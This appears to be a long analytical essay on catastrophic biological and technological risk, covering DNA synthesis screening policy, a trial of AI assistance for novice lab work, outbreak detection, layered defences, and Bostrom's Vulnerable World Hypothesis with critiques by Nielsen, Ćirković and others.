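The scientists who warned about mirror life published a 299-page technical report alongside their article. Publishing was less risky for them than it would be for someone who had found a way to make an existing virus deadlier. They estimated that nobody could act on the idea for at least ten years, and some laboratories had already announced mirror cells as a goal and would have kept working if the group had said nothing. Researchers were also unlikely to abandon a project, or funders to withdraw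 their money, without evidence they could examine. The group then held public meetings to scrutinise the report and discuss prevention.

Kalra and colleagues take a similar view of secrecy, which they consider infeasible because the materials and skills are available around the world, and destabilising because it breeds mistrust. Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret failed when one group in Paris declined to join.

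*Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments lead the communication, choose analogies carefully and prepare for misunderstandings. A vivid comparison with a weapon could get a committee's attention, but it could also suggest to someone that mirror life would make a good weapon.

The case for openness is much weaker for details that help attackers more than defenders. A legislature can decide to regulate a technology without knowing exactly how someone would misuse it. How much the makers of synthetic DNA should reveal about their safeguards also depends partly on whom the details would help more.

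### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and may delay or refuse the order. Screening can stop people who have a design for a pathogen but no sample of it. It can't stop someone who already has a sample, or a government that makes its own DNA.

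Many large suppliers screen voluntarily, but one careless company can supply the customers that all the others refuse. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34% of the world's suppliers and suggests that the two countries put screening on the agenda of their AI talks. Neither would have to give up much, since suppliers bear most of the cost and AI developers hardly any.

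American policy on nucleic acid screening has developed slowly. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of federal funding (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). In May 2025 President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace those rules within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to ask whether it had done so. The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

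Mandatory screening already had industry support. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI had joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which asked Congress to require it. Manufacturers that screen have a commercial reason to support a mandate, since they compete with companies that save money by not screening.

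*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the security non-profit NTI, describes new US rules that take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will then have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that a government standards institute has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also cover benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. In most circumstances, these machines must block any job that verified software has not cleared.

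Private laboratories and individuals are exempt, as they largely are from the ban on gain-of-function funding. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also change the policy, and the standards institute will carry out its role only if it has the money. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. Britain, where guidance is voluntary, is also considering legislation, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want American customers.

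Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out what the non-profit Sentinel Bio hopes to see by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose, as a simplification, that 80% of suppliers screen and each of them catches a dangerous order 90% of the time. The chance that a supplier chosen at random stops the order is

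0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

If a refusal has no further consequences, a buyer can weaken this protection by trying more suppliers. The chance that five such suppliers all stop the order is only 0.72⁵, or about 19%. But if the first refusal brings in the police, the chance of stopping the buyer stays at 72%. Reporting suspicious orders therefore matters about as much as refusing them.

The 72% also depends on the customer not knowing which suppliers are weak. A customer who knew could order from one of them, and the other suppliers' screening would make no difference. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and disclosures to leave enough uncertainty that an attacker could not easily tell which suppliers might let an order through.

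They acknowledge that DNA synthesis screening could weaken quickly. Checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough because of new methods of assembling DNA, and many current screening systems may need changes to cope with AI agents. As far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers. They are developing better tools, which they expect to help, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being robust.

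### Whether AI makes the work easier

Someone who obtains the right DNA still needs the skill to use it, and much of that skill is manual. The June letter warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from most people who might want them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this warning with a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

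In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless stand-in and received training only in safety and how to use AI. Half could search the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off. The judges did not know who had used AI.

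Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have made success much rarer or more than twice as common. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would probably have failed to detect the effect.

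Other results suggest a modest benefit. Participants with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, though the plausible range again included no effect. The models often made mistakes on the harder steps. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

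In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons.

These findings can both be right. Hong and colleagues measured what beginners achieved at a laboratory bench with models from mid-2025, while Anthropic gave its own judgement of what a 2026 model could do for people with money and expertise. A beginner who keeps contaminating cells may get little help from better advice, but a trained team may have the practical skills and lack a solution to one difficult problem. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to exist, so the reassuring result may be out of date, and no public trial supports the worrying one.

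### Finding an outbreak early

If prevention fails, the next layer of defense is to detect the outbreak while it is small. If infections double every five days, detecting the outbreak two weeks sooner means about one seventh as many people have caught the disease when the response begins, since 2^(14/5) ≈ 7.

Doctors usually detect a new disease when several patients have the same unusual symptoms. This works poorly for a pathogen that spreads for weeks before anyone falls ill. Testing wastewater can reveal it sooner, because infected people may shed a pathogen before they see a doctor. Most wastewater programmes test for particular diseases and could miss a new one. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample avoids that problem, but it costs more, and a rare pathogen makes up only a tiny fraction of the sequenced material. The American non-profit SecureBio has run such a programme on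 city sewage.

Governments also have to act on warnings. Chinese doctors noticed the first COVID-19 cases in December 2019, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency at the end of January 2020, but many governments did little until March. Cases that double every five days increase more than 300-fold in six weeks. International cooperation has since become harder in some respects. The United States left the WHO in January 2026. The pandemic agreement that the remaining members adopted in 2025 deferred the terms for sharing pathogen samples and vaccines to a later annex.

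### Masks, clean air and vaccines

Vaccines can end a pandemic, but they take time. Regulators first authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the genome of the virus. International health funders now aim for 100 days. Even that would be too slow by itself against a disease that nothing else restrained. At one doubling every five days, 1,000 infections would become about a billion in 100 days, if there were enough people left to infect:

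1,000 × 2²⁰ ≈ 1 billion

If other measures stretched the doubling time to 20 days, the same 1,000 infections would become 1,000 × 2⁵, or 32,000.

Masks and clean air can provide that delay, and they work without anyone having identified the pathogen. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If masks halve transmission and better ventilation and filters cut it by another 40%, each person infects

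3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

others, and the outbreak shrinks. With only one of the two measures, the figure would be 1.5 or 1.8, and the outbreak would keep growing. These measures protect people only against what spreads through the air, and they fail if people refuse them or hospitals run out, as many did in 2020.

Defenses such as cleaner indoor air and vaccines also help against ordinary flu, so they are easier to justify than measures that only protect against an attack that may never come. But governments have supported them unevenly. American engineers published a standard for controlling airborne infection in buildings in 2023, but it is voluntary unless local rules adopt it. In August 2025 the US health department began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Scientists can redesign mRNA vaccines faster than any other type.

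This last layer might offer little protection against mirror bacteria. Mirror versions of antibiotics would be much easier to make than a mirror organism, but drugs work less well without help from the immune system. Kalra and colleagues advise policymakers to treat countermeasures only as a limited fallback.

### When the layers share a weakness

As the first section showed, three independent layers that each stop 90% of attempts let only 1 in 1,000 through. Now suppose instead that 5% of attempts exploit a weakness common to all three layers and always succeed. Each layer still stops 90% overall, so it must let through a fraction q of the other attempts, where

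0.05 + 0.95 × q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.053

share that gets through all three = 0.05 + 0.95 × q³ ≈ 0.050

One attempt in 20 now succeeds, fifty times as many as before. Someone who tested each layer separately would measure 90% in both cases.

| Attempts that exploit a shared weakness | Attempts each layer stops | Attempts that get through all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 90% | About 1 in 93 |
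| 5% | 90% | About 1 in 20 |
| 10% | 90% | 1 in 10 |

The American rules of 2026 have a weakness of this sort. The limits on dangerous research and the requirement to buy screened DNA both depend on federal funding, so a private laboratory can fall outside both. Lists are another example, because a new pathogen may get past research reviewers, DNA suppliers and wastewater laboratories if they all look for the same known ones. The July research policy reduces this problem by moving away from lists, and masks and air filters also reduce it.

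The most capable attackers are likely to do better against every layer. A state programme like the Soviet one would get past the first three layers almost automatically, because the government would break the treaty in secret, approve its own research and make its own DNA. Only detection and protection would remain. If AI advice improves an attacker's planning in general, it could also weaken several layers at once, even if its effect on any one looked small.

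The standards institute plans to test DNA suppliers and their screening software with simulated attacks. These tests should find faults within that layer of defense. To find faults that layers share, testers would have to follow a single simulated attack from the research proposal through to the public health response.

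## When small groups can cause mass destruction

Few people today have both the skill to make a dangerous pathogen and the wish to release it, so defences against engineered pandemics are more likely to work. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom considers what would happen if a discovery made mass destruction easy.

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. The urn may also hold black balls, technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them. People have drawn many balls so far, mostly white. None has been black, and Bostrom attributes that to luck rather than wise policy.

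### Easy nukes

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) estimates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only roughly $50,000 if bought as electricity. The world is protected because the fuel for an atomic bomb is hard to produce, and in 1933 nobody knew that it would be.

Bostrom imagines a history in which the physicist Szilard finds that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Szilard wants to keep this secret, but he cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the American government closes every university physics department, the expelled students and professors will wonder what was so dangerous, and some of them will work it out. Physicists in other countries will discover the method independently.

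Governments could instead try to confiscate glass, metal and batteries, but these are everywhere. Extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who just want to see what happens would destroy many cities. In the optimistic version, the survivors live without glass or electricity, under strict surveillance, and the authorities execute people on the spot for keeping banned materials. In the pessimistic version, order collapses completely, and any civilization that rebuilds can still learn how to make the weapons.

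### The hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely" unless the world has sufficiently left its present condition, which he calls semi-anarchic. That condition has three features:

- States cannot police their territory well enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
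- No reliable mechanism gets states to cooperate on the gravest global problems, particularly where their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. He calls this last group "the apocalyptic residual".

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world economic output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than twice the combined death toll of the two world wars and the 1918 flu.

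Bostrom set this threshold below extinction because even people who distrust surveillance might accept much more of it to prevent the destruction of whole regions. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology threatens human survival. He mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe but does not develop it.

He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. His four types of vulnerability differ in who does the damage and why.

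| Type | Who does the damage | Example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups who want destruction | Easy nukes | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states with a strong incentive to attack or take risks | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many people, each doing slight damage for private gain | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Global governance, sometimes with stronger policing |
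| 0 | People who expect a technology to be safe and are mistaken | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" | More caution, provided that less cautious people do not follow |

A technology can create a Type 1 vulnerability by being extremely easy to use or extremely destructive. Suppose five people with some training could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

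### Why numbers matter

When one success is enough, a danger that seems negligible in each person can be overwhelming in a crowd. If each of N people has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, then

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 0.1%, the results are:

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Yearly risk | Yearly risk with half as many people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% |
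| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 99.3% |

Real attackers would not be fully independent. If they all needed the same scarce ingredient, controlling it could stop most of them at once, and the risk would be much lower than the table implies. But Bostrom expects that a first attack would give other people the idea.

The number of people who might cause mass destruction depends on how many are willing and how many are able. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred by any punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people. If one person in 1,000 has the necessary skills and equipment, and willingness and ability are unrelated, about eight of those 8,000 are also able. If a discovery brings the method within reach of one person in ten, the number rises to 800, even though no more people are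 willing.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization, for example by reducing hatred and despair, might cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%. The effect is so small because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. One person might be able to kill a million people with it, or everyone alive, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude in that range as about equally likely.

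Suppose that a million people are willing to attack, and that the number needed to devastate civilization could be anything from one to a million. Halving the willing group to 500,000 then helps only if the technology requires more than 500,000 attackers:

share of the risk removed = log₁₀(2) / 6 ≈ 5%

If the group and the range both stop at 1,000, the divisor is 3 and the share is 10%. But the estimate depends on this wide uncertainty. If a technology is so hard to use that only ten people could succeed, halving their number halves the risk, as in the first row of the table.

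### Why ordinary precautions are not enough

Stopping all invention would prevent new black balls, but Bostrom considers it unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. He thinks it makes more sense to give up particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but bomb fuel much easier to produce. Developing protective technologies first can also help, though not when protection remains much harder than destruction.

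Secrecy gives only temporary protection, because other people can make the same discovery. Some people will also publish secrets on principle. In the late 1970s the magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, believed that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from criticism. Trying to suppress a result can draw attention to it, as may have happened when scientists argued publicly over whether to publish work on bird flu.

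Restricting access works well for plutonium but would be useless against a weapon made of glass and batteries. Attackers can also look for the country with the weakest controls. Deterrence fails against people who do not mind being caught or killed. Greater caution in one laboratory does not stop a hostile group elsewhere. Assessing a risk makes people safer only if it leads to some other measure.

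These remedies can still help for a time. A new technology may at first require specialist equipment, so only people in certain laboratories can misuse it. Bostrom thinks screening applicants for jobs in those laboratories could noticeably reduce the danger for the first few years, while governments prepare for wider access. But he wants a general ability to survive any black ball, including one that arrives without warning, and he thinks only two measures, preventive policing and global governance, could provide most of it.

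### Watching everyone

Preventive policing means stopping an attack before it happens. Bostrom illustrates how far it might have to go with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates could be watched at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse.

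Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how a government could misuse such a system. He calculates that watching everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's economic output, and might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

Accuracy could be a bigger problem than cost. If the 800 people in the earlier example each made one attempt a year, the police would have to stop all but about one in 80,000 attempts to keep the risk of a catastrophe to 1% a year. If the software wrongly flagged just one in 10,000 of the world's eight billion people each year, that would be 800,000 innocent people, or 1,000 for each real attacker. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

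### Governing every country

Bostrom argues that if a single attacker could kill billions, every state would have to adopt adequate safeguards, because the attack could come from any country without them. A state that refused because its constitution protects privacy would, in his view, resemble a failed state that shelters pirates, but would endanger everyone else far more. A global institution strong enough to compel such a state could also stop governments from using black balls themselves. Strong domestic policing could not, and he acknowledges that it might make war between states more likely.

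He wants governments to consider these measures before a specific threat appears, because international agreements can take decades. The Cold War powers knew that their nuclear weapons endangered them and cost well over $10 trillion, yet they agreed only to limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take years to build, but governments might have only days or hours to respond if a blogger explained how to turn a published result into a weapon.

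As a compromise, Bostrom suggests building the system in advance but keeping it mostly switched off. He acknowledges that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a bad government would only have to switch the system on. The system could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use it, though he is unsure how well that would work.

He argues that the hypothesis provides one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not conclude that the world should adopt these measures. He lists their main dangers, such as entrenched dictators, enforced conformity and the capture of a world government by a harmful ideology, but does not weigh them against the benefits. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as better tracking of biological materials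 and equipment.

### Whether invention is like drawing from an urn

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that technological development is much less random than drawing balls from an urn. New technologies grow out of older ones through testing and improvement, so people could map how they depend on one another. Like a good mechanic's understanding of a car, the map could leave out many details if it showed what the main parts do and which ones tend to fail. Governments could then steer research away from the black balls instead of waiting for one to appear and then policing everybody.

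This is a sensible addition to Bostrom's list, and he accepts that the urn is a simplification. He suggests that in a more realistic version, strings would connect some of the balls, so that pulling out one would bring out others. But a map is most reliable close to what people already know. Ćirković cites work in the aerospace industry that ranks possible technologies using patents, expert surveys and simulations. These methods compare options that somebody has already thought of, so nobody could have used them to foresee the atomic bomb before Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

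Detailed knowledge of threats could also help people who want to cause harm. Nielsen cites a complaint by the biologist Kevin Esvelt about researchers who looked for animal viruses capable of starting a pandemic, published their genomes, and ranked them by threat. The researchers aimed to protect people, but their list would also be extremely useful to an attacker.

The urn metaphor is also misleading because a technology's colour is not fixed. Nielsen points out that fire does less harm in a society with fire engines and fireproof materials, and that a virus may be deadly in one population but trivial in another that has immunity. Whether a discovery is a black ball therefore depends partly on what people have prepared beforehand.

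### Whether anyone could test the hypothesis

Nielsen describes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which a technology that makes the end of civilization nearly inevitable is extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if governance stays as it is. Many positions lie between the two, and no ordinary experiment could decide among them, because they concern every technology that people might ever invent. The invention of a cheap device that destroyed civilization would be evidence against the friendly view, but it would come too late for anyone to use.

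Nielsen gives an example of how a fatal weakness could stay hidden. His imagined planet has an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and a surface covered in grains of magnesium, each with a thin protective coating. Ordinary fires could not burn there, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But a little oxygen and a strong enough spark could ignite the magnesium, which could then draw oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire might spread across the planet. The inhabitants would suspect the danger only once they understood the chemistry, and by then they could easily start the fire. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the science, but the example shows that a long record of safety can result from ignorance as well as from a safe environment.

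Nielsen acknowledges that he is relying on intuition when he expects cheap, simple means of mass destruction, which he calls "recipes for ruin", to exist. In his experience, physicists and chemists find such recipes easier to imagine than economists do, because they have seen simple rules produce unexpectedly violent results. An economist could fairly reply that physicists know less about how societies adapt. There is too little evidence to rely heavily on either intuition, or to treat the more optimistic view as proven because it is more familiar.

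### Whether the cure could be worse

A strong world government might create more existential risk than it removes. A totalitarian regime that nobody can ever escape would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. Today, people can sometimes flee a tyranny, and other countries may outlast or defeat it. Under a tyrannical world government, people would have nowhere to flee, and constant surveillance could make organised resistance almost impossible.

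The many-actors calculation also applies to rulers. If each new world government had a 1% chance of turning the surveillance system into a permanent tyranny, the chance that one of the first 69 would do so would be about 50%. With a new government every five years, 69 governments would span about 345 years.

The Panopticon's risks and benefits are hard to compare. It would create a danger of tyranny from the day it existed, but would protect people from black balls only if there were any. People might also recover from the devastation that Bostrom defines, whereas they could not, by definition, recover from a permanent tyranny. Someone who thinks the hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true could therefore reasonably reject the Panopticon while still wanting much better control of dangerous materials.

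Bostrom replies that refusing to build such a system might not prevent tyranny. Governments could panic after the first attack and build a worse one, whereas a system designed calmly beforehand might have better safeguards. He also argues that a world institution would need to settle only the disputes that could end in devastation, and that police would need extreme reliability only against acts that almost everyone condemns. These limits would make abuse less likely if they held. But once a government can watch everyone, the technology doesn't restrict it to looking for weapons, and it could also watch the people who want to restore the limits.

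A government that has the power to prevent a catastrophe may also fail to use it well. Many governments keep farm subsidies that economists have criticised for generations, because the farmers who benefit are well organised. A world government that no longer feared elections or foreign rivals might have even less reason to correct its mistakes.

Ćirković adds that repression could create the people surveillance is meant to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Red Guards beat her father to death and the state sends her to forced labour. She later invites aliens to invade Earth.

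A novel cannot show how often this happens, and real cases differ. Egyptian jailers tortured Ayman al-Zawahiri in the 1980s, years before he led al-Qaeda, and this may have made him more extreme. But Aum Shinrikyo formed in democratic Japan. And if, as Bostrom reasons, halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would lower Type 1 risk only slightly, doubling it would raise the risk only slightly. The objection is stronger while a weapon is still hard to use, because each additional expert with a grievance then adds substantially to the risk.

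### When fear does the damage

Measures well short of world government can also do great harm. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that research on existential risk needs to account for the dangers of exceptional actions taken in the name of preventing catastrophe. They worry that governments could misuse the field's ideas to justify emergency powers, and they want more democratic control over the policies researchers recommend.

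The American atomic bomb project, which began out of fear of a German bomb, is the clearest precedent for a protective measure that created a new danger. An attempt to impose surveillance on every country could be just as dangerous. If a nuclear-armed state refused to take part, the others would have to tolerate a gap in the system or try to force the state to comply, and trying to force it could start the kind of war they were trying to avoid.

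Defensive work can also give dangerous materials and knowledge to people who misuse them. Nielsen discusses the anthrax letters sent to American media and political offices in 2001, which killed five people. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the culprit. He was an anthrax expert at the US Army's biodefence laboratory and had helped with the investigation. Ivins died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker got his training and his anthrax from the government.

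One attack does not show that biodefence does more harm than good, since nobody knows how many attacks it has prevented. But the attack is a reason to include the risk from the people and materials a protective programme adds when judging how much safer it makes the world. The same applies to the Panopticon, whose staff would know its blind spots.

These objections are strongest against sudden, sweeping measures and much weaker against clean indoor air or better vaccines, which give nobody power over anyone else. Doing nothing can also do more harm than overreacting, so the danger of overreaction is a reason to examine each measure closely rather than reject them all.

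### Whether protection can keep up

Some critics think that new technology will supply its own remedies. Vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems might defeat an engineered disease without surveillance. If every technology capable of mass destruction has a technological remedy, developing technology faster might even be safer, because the remedy would arrive sooner.

Bostrom says that a period of vulnerability ends when people can afford to keep the technology from doing unacceptable damage. To do that, they have to deliver a protection as well as discover it. A small group needs to release a pathogen only once, while a vaccine may have to reach billions of people. If it reached 95% of the world's 8 billion people, 400 million would still be unprotected. Some weapons may also have no antidote, and Bostrom suspects that nuclear explosives are an example.

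Defenders have far more money than attackers, however, so they can afford to spend more. If a good reusable mask cost $20, masks for all eight billion people would cost $160 billion, less than 0.2% of what the world produces in a year. If people had the masks beforehand and wore them, even a pathogen that cost only a few thousand dollars to make might be manageable. For threats like this, having defenses ready in time matters more than the difference in cost.

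Nielsen notes that violence between people has declined over the past four centuries, even though science has given individuals more power to hurt one another. He credits growing cooperation, empathy and shared norms. This decline is some reason for optimism, but it is less reassuring when the outcome depends on the most violent person rather than the average one. Norway is one of the most peaceful countries in the world, yet Anders Breivik killed 77 people there in one day in 2011, and he might have killed many more with a far more powerful weapon.

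Nielsen therefore thinks safety depends on whether attackers or defenders understand the technology better. Defenders can stay ahead if they learn quickly, and minor misuse may help by revealing weaknesses while the damage is small. This works for threats that develop in steps, but it offers little protection from a weapon that is devastating the first time someone uses it.

### Between ruin and total surveillance

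Nielsen takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously but calls the Panopticon an extreme solution, best considered only if the hypothesis is very likely true and a catastrophic technology is close. This is his main practical disagreement with Bostrom, who fears that by then it would be too late to build one. As an alternative, Nielsen asks whether people could design surveillance that prevents catastrophe while leaving them at least as free as they are now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees of several kinds, and he does not expect a mathematical proof about society.

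Nielsen finds some encouragement in existing surveillance systems. Apple knows far more about him than East Germany's secret police knew about most citizens, but it seems to have done individuals much less harm. This is weak evidence about governments, because Apple cannot imprison anyone, but it does show that harm depends on more than how much information is collected. Nielsen also observes that most surveillance has developed with little outside oversight, so designers have hardly begun to look for better forms.

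Nielsen's ideas build on search warrants and the separation of powers. Different bodies would hold different parts of the system and have incentives to expose one another's abuses. Encryption could enforce some of the limits. In one example, a company that makes DNA to order would have an outside service check each encrypted order for dangerous sequences without learning what the customer was making. The company would also keep an encrypted record of its orders. If a new pathogen appeared later, investigators could test whether it matched an order, but only an independent authority could release the key that identified the customer. Nielsen reports that the SecureDNA project has built a prototype with some of these features.

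This is much better than recording everyone's life, and it would work well wherever attackers must rely on a few suppliers. But it would not detect a weapon that people could build at home from common materials, the case that led Bostrom to consider the Panopticon.

People monitoring for dangerous technology must also be able to recognise it. Nielsen imagines a nineteenth-century officer visiting the Manhattan Project, who would notice its size and secrecy but not know why anyone was enriching uranium. If dangerous techniques change quickly, those who run the monitoring will want permission to look at more and more.

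Nielsen argues that provably beneficial surveillance cannot lead to totalitarianism, in reply to people who say that widespread surveillance always does. But this follows only from how he defines the term, and does not show that anyone could build such a system. He accepts that building one may be impossible in a world where recipes for ruin are widely known. His proposal is best understood as a research programme, and a useful one, because even partial success would give governments better choices in an emergency.

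### What it would mean for the optimistic claim

The vulnerable world hypothesis, even if true, is compatible with the claim that awareness and governance can control existential risk. Bostrom predicts devastation only if the world remains semi-anarchic, so he too believes that governance could prevent it. But if the hypothesis is true, horizon scanning, adaptable regulators and treaties among willing states would not be enough. Once a weapon of mass destruction was easy to make, governments would need almost perfect control in every country, or protection so good that attacks no longer mattered.

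Awareness would also help less than optimists hope. It can lead voters and governments to pay for protection, but it cannot persuade everyone, and if a weapon were easy enough to make, a few unpersuaded people would be enough to cause mass destruction. Al-Zawahiri's memo suggests that those people might even learn what to look for from a warning.

Policing alone could not keep the total risk finite either, because even a very low yearly risk adds up without limit if it never falls. Unless policing kept improving indefinitely, lasting safety would require some protection that permanently removed the vulnerability. Until then, the risk of tyranny would add to the total. Strong policing would therefore be useful mainly for giving people time to develop such protection, and they would need a reliable way to dismantle the surveillance afterwards.
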